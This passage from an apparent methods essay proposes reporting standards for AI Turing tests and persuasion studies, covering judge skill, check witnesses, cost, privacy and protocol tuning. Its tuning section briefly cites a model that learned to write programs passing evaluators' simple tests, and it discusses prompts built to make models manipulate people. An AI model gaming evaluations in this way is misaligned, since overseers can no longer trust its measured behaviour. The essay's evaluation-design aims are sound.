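The evidence is stronger for some items than for others. Prompts and control groups have produced large differences in controlled comparisons, while the two randomised studies of bonuses for judges found no clear benefit. Judges' pay still belongs on the list because it is easy to report and could matter more in live conversations.

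If a laboratory adds only one item, it should be the result for humans under the same conditions. A Turing test should report how often judges recognise real people. A persuasion study should include a control group, and also a human persuader if the laboratory wants to say that its model is more or less persuasive than people. Without these, more precise measurements of the AI don't help much.

Laboratories would find the last item in the first row, the judges' tested skill, hardest to provide because no standard test exists. They could create one from public conversations, such as the full transcripts Jones and Bergen released from the student repeat of their two-party test. If two laboratories had their judges read the same 100 transcripts, they could report a comparable d′ for each group. If the first laboratory's judges scored 0.3 and the second's scored 0.9, a lower pass rate for the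 second laboratory's new model could easily be due to its better judges.

Such a test would have limits. A person who reads transcripts well may not ask good questions, and old conversations don't show the habits of new models. Judges could also find the answers online. Adding a few new transcripts to each round, and keeping them private until it ended, would help with the last two problems.

Laboratories could also link their tests by using the same check witness. Anyone can still run ELIZA, whereas companies withdraw their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. But ELIZA is so simple that judges may identify it and still mistake a model with a persona for a human. Using both ELIZA and an open model with a published prompt would be better, because anyone who keeps a copy of the open model can run the same version years later.

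### Standards that already exist

Researchers in language technology have used a form like this for several years. Shimorina and Belz (2022) designed *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* for studies in which people rate a computer system's output. It has questions about who the evaluators were, how researchers recruited and paid them, what instructions and answer options they received, and how researchers turned the answers into scores. These questions cover much of the table above.

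Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) showed the need for such a form when they tried to find studies worth repeating. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, they report that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical enough to repeat and had enough obtainable information. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected, which made repeating those experiments questionable. A complete form might have helped readers spot the flaws sooner, though it wouldn't have removed them.

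*Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) covers a different group of people, those who are given the same task as an AI to see which does better. Its checklist includes how researchers choose, train and pay these people, and whether they and the AI work under comparable conditions. Wei and colleagues used it to review 115 such comparisons.

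A three-party Turing test needs both documents. The datasheet covers the judge, who is an evaluator, and the checklist covers the human witness, who is a competitor. In San Diego, participants switched between the two roles. A persuasion study with human persuaders has the same structure, with the score coming from the person being persuaded.

Neither document was written for conversations in which one side hides what it is, so a laboratory would have to add several items, including the share of AIs, what judges knew about that share, the delay before replies, the number of messages and the result for a check witness. Adding a page to the existing forms would be easier than persuading companies to adopt a new form.

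### Cost, privacy, misuse and tuning

Laboratories already have most of the information in the first column of the table, so publishing it would take little work. Larger samples cost money, but Turing tests are cheap by the standards of AI development. Jones and Bergen paid their online workers about $3.80 per usable game, before platform fees and staff time. At that price, the roughly 860 games needed to show that an AI is within 5 points of a human would cost about $3,200.

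Persuasion studies are more expensive because the effects are small compared with the differences between people. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes about 3,500 people per model. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could reduce that to about 1,300, if initial and final opinions correlate at 0.8. A small company could reasonably decide to recruit fewer people and report a wide margin of error.

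Privacy is a good reason to withhold some conversations. People mention their health, families and jobs in chats, and a video call also records their face and voice. But laboratories could publish a table of verdicts without any of this. Each row could contain the system, the verdict, the length of the conversation, the group the judge came from and a random code in place of the judge's name. Small groups could be merged so that nobody could identify, for example, the only judge over 70. Laboratories could also let other researchers read the conversations under a confidentiality agreement.

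One reason to withhold a prompt is that publishing it could help people who want to deceive others. This reason is stronger for a prompt that a laboratory has spent weeks improving to make a model manipulate people than for an ordinary persona prompt, which many people can write. Jones told UC San Diego, "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans."

In that case, the laboratory could give the full prompt to a government institute or an outside evaluator and publish a description instead. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text. The hash doesn't reveal the prompt, but anyone who later receives the prompt can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed.

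A fixed protocol would also give developers something to tune their models for. A company could train a persona to be convincing for five minutes of small talk, much as the model trained by Wen and colleagues learned to write programs that passed its evaluators' simple tests. Laboratories could reduce this risk by running every model under two protocols, one that stays the same from year to year and one with new topics, judges and time limits. A model that does much better under the fixed protocol than under the new one has probably been tuned to the fixed one.

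A company that sells avatars wants a high pass rate, while one reporting on its model's dangers benefits from a low persuasion score. The second company can lower its score by choosing a weak prompt, a short conversation or a very persuasive control text, without changing any answers. Even if it reports these choices, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a stronger prompt would have doubled the score. An independent evaluator who chooses the prompt can find out, and the EU Code generally asks developers to have outside evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to running their own tests.
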